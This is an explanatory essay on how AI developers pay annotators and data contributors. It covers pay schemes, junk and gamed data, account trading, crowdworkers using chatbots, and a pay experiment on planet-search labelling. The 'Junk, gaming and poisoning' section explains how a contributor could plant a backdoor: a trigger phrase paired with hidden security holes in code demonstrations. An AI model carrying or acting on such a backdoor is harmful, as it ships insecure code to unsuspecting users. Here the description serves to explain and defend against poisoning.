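# How to pay people for AI training data without rewarding junk or poisoning

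## Who is paid for training data, and how pay can go wrong

Training data is the material an AI model learns from: text, images, recordings, and people's judgments about them. Developers collect much of it from public websites without paying anyone. They have to pay for other data, either because it doesn't exist yet or because its owner charges for it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists public web pages, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models. It also describes the company's use of data work platforms to reach workers who choose between model answers, evaluate safety and try to make models behave badly.

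An annotator labels, ranks, rates or writes training examples for pay. A contributor is anyone who earns money from training data, including annotators and sellers of whole datasets. The buyer is the company or researcher who pays for the data. Most annotators never meet the buyer. They work through crowdwork platforms or contractors, in what *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) calls managed data production systems.

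The buyer wants data that will improve a model, but cannot see how much effort went into it. An annotator who skips the effort saves time, and the buyer bears the loss. Economists call this moral hazard. A homeowner can at least inspect a roofer's work afterwards, but inspection helps less with judgments about AI answers. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons. Often there is no true label to compare with, because people may legitimately prefer different answers. And the finished model's performance is a late and noisy measure of any one annotator's work, because thousands of other people's data went into the same model.

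### What buyers pay for

The simplest kind of training data to buy is a label, an answer attached to an existing item. For example, a labeller might outline the pedestrians in a street photograph or mark a post as violent. The news agency AFP interviewed a Kenyan labeller who outlined wounds in crime scene photographs, the kind of work used to build a system that writes autopsy reports (*Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work*, Dawn, 2025). During training, the developer adjusts the model until it produces the label when given the item.

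A written demonstration works the same way, except that the annotator writes the target. The annotator gets or invents a prompt and writes the answer a good model would give. The model then learns to imitate that answer, usually after it has learned general language from a much larger body of text. Demonstrations can be expensive. One company paid at least 300 people $100 an hour to answer expert biology questions, according to The Information's *Mercor's Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. Each question took about two hours, so an answer cost around $200. One question was to compare laboratory methods for testing thousands of DNA variants on a budget of under $50,000.

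Preference comparisons require less from annotators. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) reproduces the guidelines for 16 annotators who compared research reports written by AI. Each page showed a query and two reports side by side, labeled with neutral names and stripped of every clue to the source model. Annotators had to pick one report and give their main reason in one to three sentences. The researchers used the choices for training and the reasons only for auditing.

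Such choices feed reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The developer first collects many pairs of answers and records which one a person preferred. It then trains a second model, the reward model, to give each answer a score, called a reward, so that the gap between two rewards predicts which answer a person will choose. In the usual formula, if answer A has reward a and answer B has reward b, the probability that a person prefers A is e^a / (e^a + e^b). Equal rewards give 50%, and a gap of one point gives about 73%. The developer then adjusts the original model to produce answers with high rewards. A related method, direct preference optimization, skips the reward model and adjusts the original model using the pairs themselves. Both methods treat each choice as evidence of what people want, so if annotators habitually choose the longer answer, the model learns to write long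 answers.

Buyers also pay people to write rubrics, which are checklists for judging answers to a particular prompt. Rubrics matter most where no program can check the answer. In such areas, rubrics and preferences are the two dominant kinds of supervision, according to *JudgmentBench* (2026). A feature by The Verge and New York Magazine, excerpted in Briefly's *The laid-off lawyers and PhDs training AI to steal their careers*, describes hundreds of people writing prompts, ideal responses, and then a detailed checklist of what made each response ideal. In a small example from *Autorubric* (2026), experts curated an average of 7.44 yes/no criteria for each of 402 prompts. A separate AI judge marked each criterion, and the combined score became the reward used in training.

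A common way to combine the marks is to add up the points for the criteria an answer satisfies. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, point out that two very different answers can then earn the same reward. A bad criterion in the checklist affects every answer the model tries for that prompt, whereas a wrong label spoils only one item. Training also rewards the model for exploiting the bad criterion. *RubricCraft* (2026) says that a rubric's defects become the target of training once the rubric is used as a reward.

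Developers have more recently begun buying recordings, mostly to train robots. *Folding clothes, making coffee and sandwich* (AFP, in Dawn, 2026) describes a woman in Chennai who is paid 250 rupees (a little over two dollars) per hour of video to film herself slicing mangoes with a smartphone strapped to her head. Other contributors record conversations on assigned topics for clients who study speech. Robot developers use the first-person video alongside simulation and demonstrations on real robots, and they still have to translate a human hand's movements into ones a robot can make. How much the footage is worth depends heavily on what the buyer already has. *In the Race for Robot Training Data* (Shao, 2026) cites Shawn Shen, whose company Memories.ai sells first-person video, as saying that customers increasingly want a wider range of workplaces, tasks and camera angles. At one Indian studio,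 staff change the wallpaper after several thousand hours of filming to give clients more variety.

Lastly, a buyer can acquire a whole dataset, such as a hospital's scans or a publisher's archive, and use it at any stage, from the first general training to the last specialised adjustment. The buyer has to value the dataset as a whole and account for how much it overlaps with data the buyer already has, since a million duplicate sentences would add very little.

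### Forms of payment

Five ways of paying cover most of the arrangements, and buyers often mix them.

- Under a piece rate the buyer pays a fixed sum for each item, whatever its quality. A Venezuelan labeller in AFP's 2025 report earned between 5 and 25 US cents per task.
- Hourly pay buys time. It is common in advertised work: on 4 December 2026, AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* counted 3,988 open roles that stated an hourly rate.
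- A piece rate with rejection pays only for the items that the buyer accepts after a check, so the contributor bears the loss on the rest.
- Performance-based payment adds a bonus if the work passes a quality test. The test often uses golden questions, items with a known answer that the buyer hides among the ordinary ones. The bonus may be all or nothing, or it may rise in a straight line with average measured quality; Liu and colleagues analyse both.
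- A share of measured value suits whole datasets. The buyer estimates how much better a model performs with a contributor's data than without it, and divides the money accordingly.

An example of mixing is a platform in China described in *一小时10元，她把自己卖给机器人* (易, 2026). It pays a base of 20 yuan for each hour of valid video and excludes invalid footage. Contributors can reach 45 yuan an hour only with daily bonuses.

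A plain piece rate rewards speed, even when the work is careless. Suppose a buyer pays $0.20 for each yes/no item, and careful work takes 60 seconds an item while careless clicking takes 5. In an hour, the careful annotator finishes 60 items and earns $12, while the careless one finishes 720 and earns $144. These numbers are invented, and the gap on a real task may be much smaller.

Rejecting wrong answers alone would not close a gap of that size. Someone clicking at random on yes/no items is right half the time, so they would still earn $72 an hour even if the buyer could identify every wrong answer and refused to pay for it. That is six times what the careful annotator would earn without making a single mistake. A flat wage of $12 an hour removes the reward for speed, since both annotators then earn the same. But it also lets an annotator click through an item in 5 seconds and rest for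 the other 55 without losing pay.

### Junk, gaming and poisoning

Careless clicking is only one of the problems with paid data. It helps to sort these problems by the contributor's aim, because people with very different aims can give the same wrong answer.

Junk is data made with little or no effort by someone who wants only the payment, like the random clicker in the $0.20 task. Liu and colleagues model such a person as someone who, on each item, either judges carefully or in effect flips a coin. If 80% of careful people would prefer answer A, and an annotator judges half of the items carefully, the annotator will choose A 65% of the time (half of 80% plus half of 50%). The preference is still there but weaker, so the buyer needs more data to detect it. Junk can also be biased rather than random. An annotator who pastes in a chatbot's answers saves just as much effort, and those answers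 all share the chatbot's bias.

Gaming means raising the score that decides pay without raising the value of the data. The filming app that the woman in Chennai uses announces "hands not detected" when she is not recording properly. A contributor could pass that check by keeping both hands in view and repeating the same idle movement over an empty counter for an hour. The hour might well count for payment, but a robot developer would gain almost nothing from it because, as 易 notes, repeated footage has limited value. This example is hypothetical, and nothing in AFP's account suggests that anyone does this. A contributor may also work hard to find out what a check measures, if that pays better than making good data.

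Poisoning is contributing data chosen to make the trained model misbehave. Suppose a contributor writes programming demonstrations, nearly all of them clean and correct. In a few, the prompt contains an odd phrase and the code in the answer has a hidden security hole. A model that learns this pattern will write sound code unless the prompt contains the phrase. The planted behaviour is called a backdoor, and the phrase is its trigger. The contributor may be slow, skilled and conscientious, and could earn every quality bonus, but their goal lies outside the payment scheme.

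These aims matter because, at least in principle, pay affects each one differently. People who submit junk to save time have reason to stop once careful work pays better, while those who game a measure have reason to study the next one. A poisoner may not care about the rate and may even work at a loss. Theoretical work also tends to treat the cases separately. Liu and colleagues contrast their own annotators, who mislabel at random to save effort, with those in a 2024 model by Hao and Duan, who misreport on purpose to pull the combined result towards their own interests. The second kind of annotator comes close to poisoning because they want to change the AI model, although the change may be no worse than a tilt towards their own taste.

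### The honest annotator who disagrees

A careful, honest annotator may also prefer the answer that most people reject. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the examples of a detailed answer that pleases one user but seems too wordy to another, and a cautious answer that suits a dangerous subject but irritates in casual conversation. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 25 human ratings for each answer to a set of open-ended questions, and found that raters largely agreed on some answers and differed widely on others.

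Checking annotators against the majority can penalize honest people who disagree with it. Suppose most annotators prefer longer answers, but one sincerely prefers shorter ones and sides with the majority on only 40% of items. Someone who clicks at random between two options will side with the majority about half the time. If the buyer pays only for agreement, the random clicker earns more than the sincere annotator.

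Whether that counts as a mistake depends on what the buyer wants. When OpenAI built InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF, its researchers gave candidates a "soft" rejection if they agreed with the researchers' own judgments less than 75% of the time. This screen was for hiring, not pay, but it would have counted against many honest dissenters. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) points out that the researchers were open about wanting the model to match their own preferences, and that they hired people who could extend those preferences to more cases. The screen makes sense for that purpose, but much less for a buyer who wants to learn what the public thinks.

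Dropping annotators who contradict their own earlier answers can remove attentive people who have no settled opinion. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that many annotations record views people made up on the spot. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators from existing data, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. So choosing whom to drop or stop paying can change what the model learns about harm, even if no annotator was cheating.

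### What different kinds of evidence can show

Research on paying for training data comes from several fields whose researchers seldom cite each other. Observational studies of paid data work can show what annotators and buyers do under real contracts, but they can rarely isolate the effect of pay, because the task and the workforce usually differ too. Randomised experiments can show that a change in pay caused a change in the work, for the tasks and people in the experiment. Contract theory can show how much checking and how large a bonus would make careful work worthwhile for an annotator, if annotators respond to money as the model assumes. Peer prediction scores people by how their answers relate to other people's when nobody knows the correct one. Research on it can show under what assumptions honest answers earn the most, and whether real people behave accordingly. Poisoning experiments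 can show how much bad data it takes to harm a model, but because the researchers plant the data themselves, these experiments cannot show who would do it for real or what payment would dissuade them.

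## What has happened where annotators are paid at scale

### Advertised rates and actual earnings

Platforms advertise very different rates for what looks like the same work. For roles open to US residents on 4 December 2026, AITraining.jobs found that the best-paying platform typically offered 4.35 times the hourly rate of the worst-paying one. The widest gap was in law, medicine and finance, where Surge AI advertised a median of $300 an hour and Volga Partners $24. That category can include both surgeons and bookkeepers, which may explain some of the difference. But in finance and accounting alone, the same two companies advertised $180 and $18, though those figures include roles outside the United States.

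Advertised rates are also a poor guide to earnings, because annotators often have to wait for work. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the Communications Workers of America union and the organisation TechEquity, draws on a survey of 160 US data workers and 15 interviews. The median respondent earned $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and about a quarter spent more than eight. Only 30% said they earned anything for that time. Someone with the median wage and hours who also waited eight hours unpaid would average about $11.76 an hour. The union campaigns for these workers and the sample is small, so the figures may not hold for the whole workforce.

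Other unpaid time comes before a project starts. Many of the complaints concern Outlier, a platform owned by the data annotation company Scale AI. Its workers told The Guardian (*Porn, dog poo and social media snaps*) that they had to sit repeated, unpaid interviews with an AI to qualify for some assignments. Five current and former contractors complained to Business Insider (*Pay cuts, poaching, and pivoting*) of lower pay and long unpaid onboarding. Some Outlier contractors also said they were not paid for finished work, according to Inc. (2024). The same article mentions a class action against another annotation company, Invisible Technologies, over unpaid overtime and late wages. These are allegations, and none comes with a count of how many people were affected.

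### Hourly pay in practice

Mercor, a company that supplies annotators to AI developers, advises buyers to pay by the hour, at least at the start of a project. It argues that people on per-task pay rush and pick the easy tasks, so the buyer ends up with too few hard examples. It also argues that a per-task price soon becomes wrong, because developers keep revising the instructions and each revision changes how long a task takes. Agreeing on a price can take weeks, whereas an hourly rate can stay the same when the task changes.

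Mercor has a commercial interest in this advice. It takes a fixed percentage of what annotators earn, so it makes more money when rates are higher or the work takes longer. Mercor partly acknowledges this, warning that vendors can have a reason to recommend overqualified people. It supports the advice by reasoning about incentives and noting that many of its clients pay by the hour, but it gives no measurements of quality under the two schemes. The reasoning may still be right, and researchers have tested parts of it in randomised experiments.

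Hourly pay gives people a reason to work slowly, and buyers respond by watching them. Mercor mentions Hubstaff, a program that tracks working time. Outlier workers told The Guardian that Hubstaff monitored them constantly and could take screenshots of the websites they visited. A source at Scale AI told the newspaper that the company used Hubstaff to pay people accurately, not to "actively monitor" them.

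Platforms may also set an expected time for each task. More than half of the workers in the union's survey who had such a target felt that it was often too short to do the task accurately. A time limit can give hourly work much of the pressure of a piece rate. Suppose an annotator earns $15 an hour, but the platform pays for at most 5 minutes on a task that takes 8 minutes to do well. Careful work then earns $1.25 for 8 minutes, or about $9.40 an hour, while anyone who rushes to finish within 5 minutes still earns $15 an hour. Mercor lists such a cap as a way to stop people lingering on tasks, but warns that it discourages them from taking complex ones.

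### Spam in Scale AI's programme for Google

In June 2025, shortly after Meta paid $14 billion for 49% of Scale AI, Inc. magazine reported on internal documents from the company. The documents concern "Bulba Experts", a programme to train Google's AI systems that was supposed to employ experts in the relevant fields. According to Landymore's summary of the report, *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*, contributors flooded the programme with what the documents call "spam" between March 2023 and April 2024. (Landymore calls this 11 months, but the dates are about 13 months apart.) The spam included gibberish, incorrect information and "GPT-generated thought processes", presumably reasoning that contributors had a chatbot write for them.

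Former contractors told Inc. that many of the spammers still got paid because it had become almost impossible to catch them all. Some who were caught came back and hid their location. A former manager who reviewed submissions said that clients wanted people with certain degrees, but nobody verified the degrees. The manager also recalled Scale's allocation team sending 800 spammers into the team at once. Supervisors were advised to check entries with ZeroGPT, a tool meant to detect text from ChatGPT. Some memos called for refusing or removing contributors from whole countries, including Egypt, Pakistan, Kenya and Venezuela. Such a ban excludes careful workers along with careless ones, and a spammer who can get an account from another country may continue.

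A Scale spokesperson said the story was full of inaccuracies and that the documents showed clear safeguards for finding and removing spam before anything went to customers. Even if those safeguards caught all the junk, Scale could still have paid spammers for it, losing money without harming Google's data. How much junk reached Google, if any, is not public.

The case is also weak evidence about pay. Landymore does not mention whether the contributors earned by the task or by the hour, and the programme had other problems that could have produced bad data under either scheme. It had too few people to track down the spammers, and it gave expert questions to people without the expertise. Some of the "incorrect information" may have come from contributors who tried hard at questions they could not answer, and a stronger incentive would not have helped them.

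Business Insider separately found that Scale had been running projects for Google, Meta and xAI from public Google Docs. Its reporters reviewed thousands of pages in 85 documents, some of which anyone with the link could edit, according to TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*. The documents included lists that marked workers as "cheating". These lists fit Scale's statement that it was looking for bad work, but they record suspicions, and it is hard to say how many of the listed workers had cheated without knowing how Scale identified them.

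### Sold and shared accounts

Removing a cheat only works if the platform knows who is behind an account. Two journalists went undercover for AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* in online groups where people trade accounts on Outlier and similar platforms. The trade exists because platforms pay according to the worker's country. A person in Kenya can earn much more through a Canadian or Spanish account, and the account's owner gets a share without doing the work.

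In one of the journalists' tests, a man with a Kenyan phone number asked a Spaniard they had invented for the personal details needed to open an Outlier account. The man said he prepared ten false accounts a day. The journalists stopped when the platform asked for photo identification, so they did not learn whether the account would have passed that check. They then tried to buy an account that supposedly paid $35 an hour. The seller took $100, demanded another $50 and never handed over the account. Some of this market is fraud against would-be workers, so the number of accounts on offer is a bad guide to the number in use.

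The journalists also posed as the owner of an account and offered 40% of its earnings to whoever did the work. Six people from Kenya discussed the offer. One said an account owner in Canada was already giving him 50%. Another, who managed a team, complained that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts. Outlier did not answer the journalists' questions directly, but said every contributor must pass an identity check and that it investigates and deactivates suspicious accounts. Business Insider's *AI training is booming* reports at least 100 Facebook groups selling access to real or fake accounts. Meta removed about 40 groups and pieces of content after the reporters contacted it.

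Someone working under a false identity can still do good work. The man with the Canadian account said that people lose accounts by submitting poor work, and that he kept his by doing good work. He may well have been a better annotator than the account's owner. But the buyer's incentives no longer reach the worker as intended. Someone who gets 40% of a $35 hourly rate earns $14 an hour, and a warning or ban applies to an account that belongs to somebody else. Claims about expertise are also unreliable if the person who passed the entry test is not the one answering the questions.

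### Chatbots doing the paid work

Even the right person may hand the task to a chatbot. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) made an early attempt to measure this in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*. Around 1 June 2023, they offered workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdwork platform, $1 to summarise a medical abstract in about 100 words. They trained a classifier to distinguish summaries people had written in an earlier study from ones ChatGPT produced, then ran it on 46 new summaries. It attributed 33% to 46% of them to a chatbot, depending on the confidence threshold. The sample was small and the task suited chatbots unusually well, so these figures don't estimate chatbot use in crowdwork generally.

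Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) ran a follow-up on Prolific, a platform that recruits people for research. In *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, they estimated that about a third of 168 workers used a chatbot for the same kind of summary. In a second experiment with 720 workers, they explicitly asked some of them not to use a chatbot and showed them the abstract as an image, which they could not copy. Estimated use was 15.9% in that group and 27.6% among workers who got neither measure.

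The summaries that the classifier flagged as chatbot-written kept 40.1% of the keywords carrying essential information, against 31.2% for the rest, but they were also much more alike. A buyer who paid a bonus for keywords would have rewarded the people who used a chatbot. That may be fine if the buyer only wants good summaries, although it could get them more cheaply by asking the chatbot directly. It defeats the purpose if the buyer wants to know what people think is important.

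More recent measurements of chatbot use vary enormously between platforms. In July and August 2025, Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran the same five-minute survey on Prolific and Mechanical Turk, paying $1.25 on both and accepting only US workers with approval rates above 98%. They suspected chatbot use when someone pasted in long outside text in certain patterns or admitted to using AI. By these criteria, they suspected 8% of 50 people on Prolific and 83.7% of 49 on Mechanical Turk. Many of the Mechanical Turk participants also had closely related internet addresses, which may mean they were working together. Since the task, pay and entry requirements were the same, the difference must come from something else about the two platforms, most likely who works there and how well the platform vets them.

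When copy and paste was blocked on Mechanical Turk, suspected chatbot use was lower, at 27.5% or more, but 29.4% of participants gave junk answers, such as a bare "yes" to an open question or "traffic jam" to a question about data policies. The block seems to have made chatbots harder to use without giving people any reason to do the work themselves.

*AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) used workers' ChatGPT conversations to measure chatbot use, which the studies above had to infer from the text, from behaviour or from what people admitted. The researchers recruited 408 Prolific workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly and had agreed to share their chat histories and their records of paid studies. They matched the two by time, covering 712,930 submissions between December 2022 and February 2026. Workers had used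 ChatGPT on 1% of the submissions, and the researchers detected no rise in that rate over the period.

That 1% is compatible with much higher figures in other studies because it counts submissions, not people. As many as 68% of the 408 workers had used ChatGPT on a paid study at least once, but 21 people accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. Surveys that ask workers to report their own use find fewer users. Sehgal and colleagues surveyed 2,500 Prolific workers, and 11% of those asked directly said they had ever used AI on a study. *Hybrid Panels* (2026) surveyed 1,201 Prolific users in Germany, of whom 6% reported using AI to write or choose answers and 73% reported no use at all. An article from Stanford GSB describes a survey of about 800 Prolific users in which nearly a third had used chatbots in some of their survey work. The questions differed, so these numbers don't form a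 trend.

The 1% figure could be too low, since most of the 408 workers also used other AI services that the researchers could not see. It could also be too high for Prolific as a whole, because everyone in the sample was a regular ChatGPT user. I would not assume that a rate from research studies applies to commercial annotation, where one person may do similar tasks for weeks and has more time to work out what a chatbot can do.

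Sehgal and colleagues' findings about payment may matter more than the rate. Researchers approved 99.6% of the assisted submissions, about the same as for unassisted ones. In the 60 cases where the study's instructions explicitly banned AI and a payment decision was on record, the worker was always paid. These researchers could reject bad work, but in practice they paid a plain piece rate. With a 0.4% chance of rejection on a $1.25 survey, a worker's expected loss is half a cent of pay, plus some damage to an approval rating that other buyers may check.

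About half of the assisted submissions involved a choice, a rating or an exact answer, which Prolific's chatbot detector doesn't cover because it screens only open-ended questions. More than half involved something subjective, such as an attitude or a preference. This is worrying for anyone buying preference data, which consists of such choices. A copied preference looks the same as a real one, so researchers have tried to detect copying by comparing people's answers with each other.

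### AI agents as paid participants

A person who asks a chatbot for help with a survey is still there to read the questions, but an AI agent, a program that operates the browser by itself, can in principle take the whole survey and collect the money. *Reply to Westwood* (Rothschild, Barari and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers have been confusing these two problems. It is much easier to show that an agent can finish one survey than that it can maintain a believable identity on a platform that tracks its participants over time. One author works for Prolific and another used to advise it.

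Prolific also funded *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, a study of how common AI agents are in online surveys. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies looked automated, compared with about 16% of 400 responses from Mechanical Turk. The researchers suspected that the flagged responses came from older scripts, because their quality was poor and the modern chatbots the researchers tested did better than people on nearly every measure. Sean Westwood, a political scientist whose own study had shown that agents could pass such surveys, objected that outsiders cannot check the result because Prolific has not given them access to its detector.

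*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* reports higher rates. Across seven platforms, between 6% and 41% of participants failed its tests for AI, compared with 2.4% of people whom the researchers had verified in person. The tests may also flag people who rely heavily on a chatbot, so the share of true agents could be lower. Cost may not keep the rate down for long. In *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026) put the running cost per survey between the price of the electricity alone and $1.81.

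### Deliberate poisoning

Everyone described so far seems to have wanted money. The spammers at Scale, the people renting accounts and the workers pasting from chatbots showed no interest in how the finished model would behave. None of these reports documents a paid contributor planting data to make a model misbehave.

That is very weak evidence that it has not happened, because none of these reporters and researchers set out to look for poisoning. They found gibberish, duplicate addresses and pasted text, which all come from people saving effort. A poisoner who wrote careful examples and mixed in a few bad ones would show none of those signs. The account trade shows that a person can sometimes get onto a platform under another name, which would help someone with worse motives. AlgorithmWatch asked Outlier whether shared accounts could give malicious people access to sensitive material, and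 the company's statement did not address the question.

### Low pay, bad instructions or the wrong people

Low pay explains only part of these problems. Workers do link the two, and someone on $15 an hour with unpaid waiting has an obvious reason to hurry. But Xu and Malkin paid the equivalent of $15 an hour on both platforms and found a tenfold difference in chatbot use between them. Sehgal and colleagues found that ChatGPT use was somewhat more common on studies with higher rewards, perhaps because those studies ask for harder work. Neither result shows that raising pay would fail.

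Bad instructions could also explain a good deal of bad data. In the union's survey, 87% of respondents said they regularly got tasks they hadn't been adequately trained for. An annotator who misunderstands a task makes the same mistake on every item, whatever the pay, and may look like a cheat to a supervisor comparing answers. Short time limits make this worse because they discourage people from rereading the guidelines. A bonus for accuracy would mostly go to annotators who had guessed correctly what the instructions meant.

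Workers also complain that they cannot tell how platforms judge them. The union's report lists unclear evaluation metrics and loss of access to work among their problems, and *High pay, chaotic scheduling* (Bitter, 2026) reports that contractors who train AI for Uber have similar complaints about dismissals. Platforms sometimes remove workers for reasons unrelated to quality. *AI firm fires 1,000 contractors* (Ettinger) describes Scale cutting off more than 1,000 people on a single Monday, some while they were typing, which Scale attributed to a change in business strategy. The threat of dismissal gives annotators less reason to do good work if good work does not protect their jobs.

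Scale AI reports in *Scale and Remotasks* that nearly 75% of more than 5,000 workers on Remotasks, another of its platforms, rated their satisfaction at 4 or 5 out of 5. In the union's survey, 86% worried about meeting their financial responsibilities. A person could truthfully give both answers, but each organisation had an interest in the result, and a company that surveys its current workers will probably miss those who left or lost access. Press reports overrepresent complaints, because people with a grievance have more reason to call a journalist and smoothly run projects rarely produce leaks.

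None of these cases compares two pay schemes on the same work. Platforms that pay more also recruit in different countries, check credentials differently and offer different tasks, and any of these could explain a difference in their data.

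## Experiments comparing pay by the item with pay by the hour

To isolate the effect of pay, researchers have to give similar people the same task and change only how they are paid. Mao, Kamar and colleagues did this in *Volunteering vs. Work for Pay* (2013), with Amazon Mechanical Turk workers who searched for planets around distant stars. The job resembles a lot of AI labelling because workers drew boxes around the interesting parts of a picture, some of which were hard to make out, and nobody could see how carefully the workers looked.

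### Searching for planets

The pictures came from Kepler, a space telescope that measured the brightness of more than 160,000 stars about every half hour. A light curve is a graph of one star's brightness over time. When a planet passes in front of the star, which astronomers call a transit, it blocks some of the light and the curve dips for a few hours or longer. The fraction of light blocked is the square of the ratio of the planet's radius to the star's. Jupiter would dim the Sun by about 1%, and Earth would dim it by about 0.01%. A shallow dip can look like noise because stars flicker and the telescope's measurements contain errors.

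Volunteers on the website Planet Hunters had been searching these curves since December 2010. To find out how many transits the volunteers missed, the project's astronomers added artificial ones to real curves. Mao and colleagues used 250 of these altered curves, with up to six artificial transits each, and mixed in 750 that had no transits as far as anyone knew. They therefore had a correct answer for every item, which buyers of training data often lack. They measured difficulty by dividing the noise in the curve by the depth of the dip. At 0.2 the dip is five times as deep as the typical noise and fairly easy to spot. At 1.0 it is only as deep as the noise, and people can easily miss it.

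Each worker saw a random series of curves and could stop at any point. The researchers randomly assigned workers to earn money for each mark they drew, for each curve they finished, or for each minute they worked. Pay did not depend on accuracy. A banner at the top of the screen showed workers how they were being paid and their total so far.

Each pay scheme can be abused in an obvious way, so the researchers set limits. Workers could draw at most eight marks on a curve and had to spend at least five seconds on it. Anyone who did nothing for two minutes got a warning, and after three minutes the session ended. Nobody could work for more than an hour or on more than 200 curves.

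Setting comparable rates took two attempts. In a pilot with over 200 workers, the researchers chose prices that would have paid $4.80 an hour under every scheme if people had worked like the volunteers. The paid workers worked differently, and those paid by the curve averaged $8.06 an hour and those paid by the mark $10.99, with some making over $30. Workers began comparing their earnings on online forums and wondering why the task paid some of them so well. Mercor's complaint that per-task prices are hard to get right seems fair, since the researchers had good data on how volunteers worked and still set one price that paid more than double the hourly rate they intended.

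The main experiment used new recruits, who were asked not to discuss the task. The price per curve fell from 5.57 to 3.31 cents and the price per mark from 4.53 to 1.97 cents, while the rate per minute stayed at 8 cents.

### Speed, precision and recall

The 356 workers in the main experiment examined over 17,000 light curves. Mao and colleagues scored the workers on precision, the share of a worker's boxes that fall on true transits, and recall, the share of true transits that the worker marks. Suppose a curve has four transits and a worker draws five boxes, three of them in the right place. The worker's precision is 60% (3/5) and recall is 75% (3/4). Drawing more boxes tends to raise recall and lower precision.

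| Payment | Average earnings per hour | Seconds per curve | Marks per curve | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.97 cents per mark | $4.80 | 28 | 1.90 | 0.635 | 0.485 |
| 3.31 cents per curve | $5.58 | 21 | 1.38 | 0.660 | 0.454 |
| 8 cents per minute | $4.80 | 35 | 1.35 | 0.713 | 0.497 |
| None (volunteers) | none | about 50 | 1.25 | 0.656 | 0.518 |

Workers paid by the mark drew about 40% more marks than those paid by the minute but found a slightly smaller share of the transits, so most of their extra marks must have been false alarms. Workers paid by the curve were the fastest and missed the most transits. Workers paid by the minute had the best precision and recall of the three paid groups, but took over 60% longer per curve than those paid by the curve. They were idle for about 15% of their time, compared with 10% in the other groups. Even without the idle time, they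 spent roughly 29 seconds on a curve, compared with 19 for workers paid by the curve.

The ranking changed with difficulty. On easy curves, workers paid by the minute found the most transits. On the hardest ones, the volunteers and the workers paid by the mark did best, and those paid by the curve did worst by a wide margin. Workers paid by the mark will box doubtful dips that others leave alone, and on a noisy curve some of those dips are planets. So paying by the mark might suit a buyer who wants people to flag possibly dangerous chatbot answers, if an expert will check every flag. It would be a bad choice if the flags went straight into training, because false alarms are all errors in the same direction and the model would learn to flag too much.

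People may have made the extra marks in good faith. The researchers had wondered beforehand whether people paid by the mark might subconsciously see more transits, but they could not tell from their data whether this happened or people padded their counts deliberately. If the bias is subconscious, a buyer cannot fix it by removing cheaters.

Pay by the minute looks less impressive after accounting for cost. At the workers' actual speeds, it cost about 4.6 cents per curve, compared with 3.3 cents for pay by the curve. After adjusting for recall, it cost about a quarter more per transit found. A buyer could have paid by the curve and spent the difference on a second opinion for 40% of the curves. This might have found more planets if the second person noticed different dips from the first, but it would also have added false alarms. Mao and colleagues did not test such combinations. Their results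 are good evidence that pay by time makes each person's work more accurate, but they don't show which scheme gives the best data for a fixed budget.

The volunteers did about as well as the paid workers, and their accuracy fell less as the curves got harder. This comparison is less controlled than the others because the volunteers chose the project themselves and used a different interface. It sometimes included extra questions, which may account for part of their 50 seconds.

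### Why few workers took the easy money

Most surprisingly, these workers passed up a lot of money. Someone paid by the curve could have clicked to the next one every five seconds and earned almost $24 an hour until they reached the limit of 200 curves. The average worker in that group took four times as long and earned $5.58.

The exit survey suggests a reason. Many people said they had stopped because they weren't sure they were doing the task well. Some cared about giving the researchers good data. Others feared having their work rejected, which would cost them the payment and lower their approval rating. So although the official payment ignored quality, workers still believed that quality could affect their income. This fear would probably be weaker among people who have learned that buyers approve nearly everything, as they did in the Prolific studies that Sehgal and colleagues examined.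 With those workers, piece rates could produce much worse work than they did here.

An hour-long experiment also cannot show how people work after months on an hourly wage, when they have had time to learn how slowly they can safely go. The researchers did not impose productivity quotas either, which vendors may combine with hourly pay, according to *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021).

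### Higher rates and quotas

When Mao and colleagues cut their prices after the pilot, they assumed people would work in much the same way for less money. They based this partly on two 2009 Mechanical Turk experiments by Yahoo researchers Mason and Watts, which found that higher pay increased the amount of work people did but not its quality.

In one task, workers put jumbled traffic-camera photographs back in order. The Penn Gazette, the University of Pennsylvania's alumni magazine, described it in a report on a talk by Watts. The camera took the photographs two seconds apart, so their order was hard to work out when traffic was slow. Each worker was in one of three pay grades and did not know the other two existed. Better-paid workers sorted more photographs, but no more accurately. The magazine mentions a bonus for accuracy, whereas Mao and colleagues describe the payment as a fixed sum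 for each task. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the size of a piece rate than about bonuses.

Mason and Watts explained the result by anchoring, the tendency to judge a value by the first number one sees. In a survey afterwards, workers who had earned more thought the work was worth more, and workers at every pay level typically named a fair price above what they had received. Someone paid five cents for a set of photographs comes to think the job is worth a little over five cents, and feels no better treated than someone who is paid one cent and thinks it should be two.

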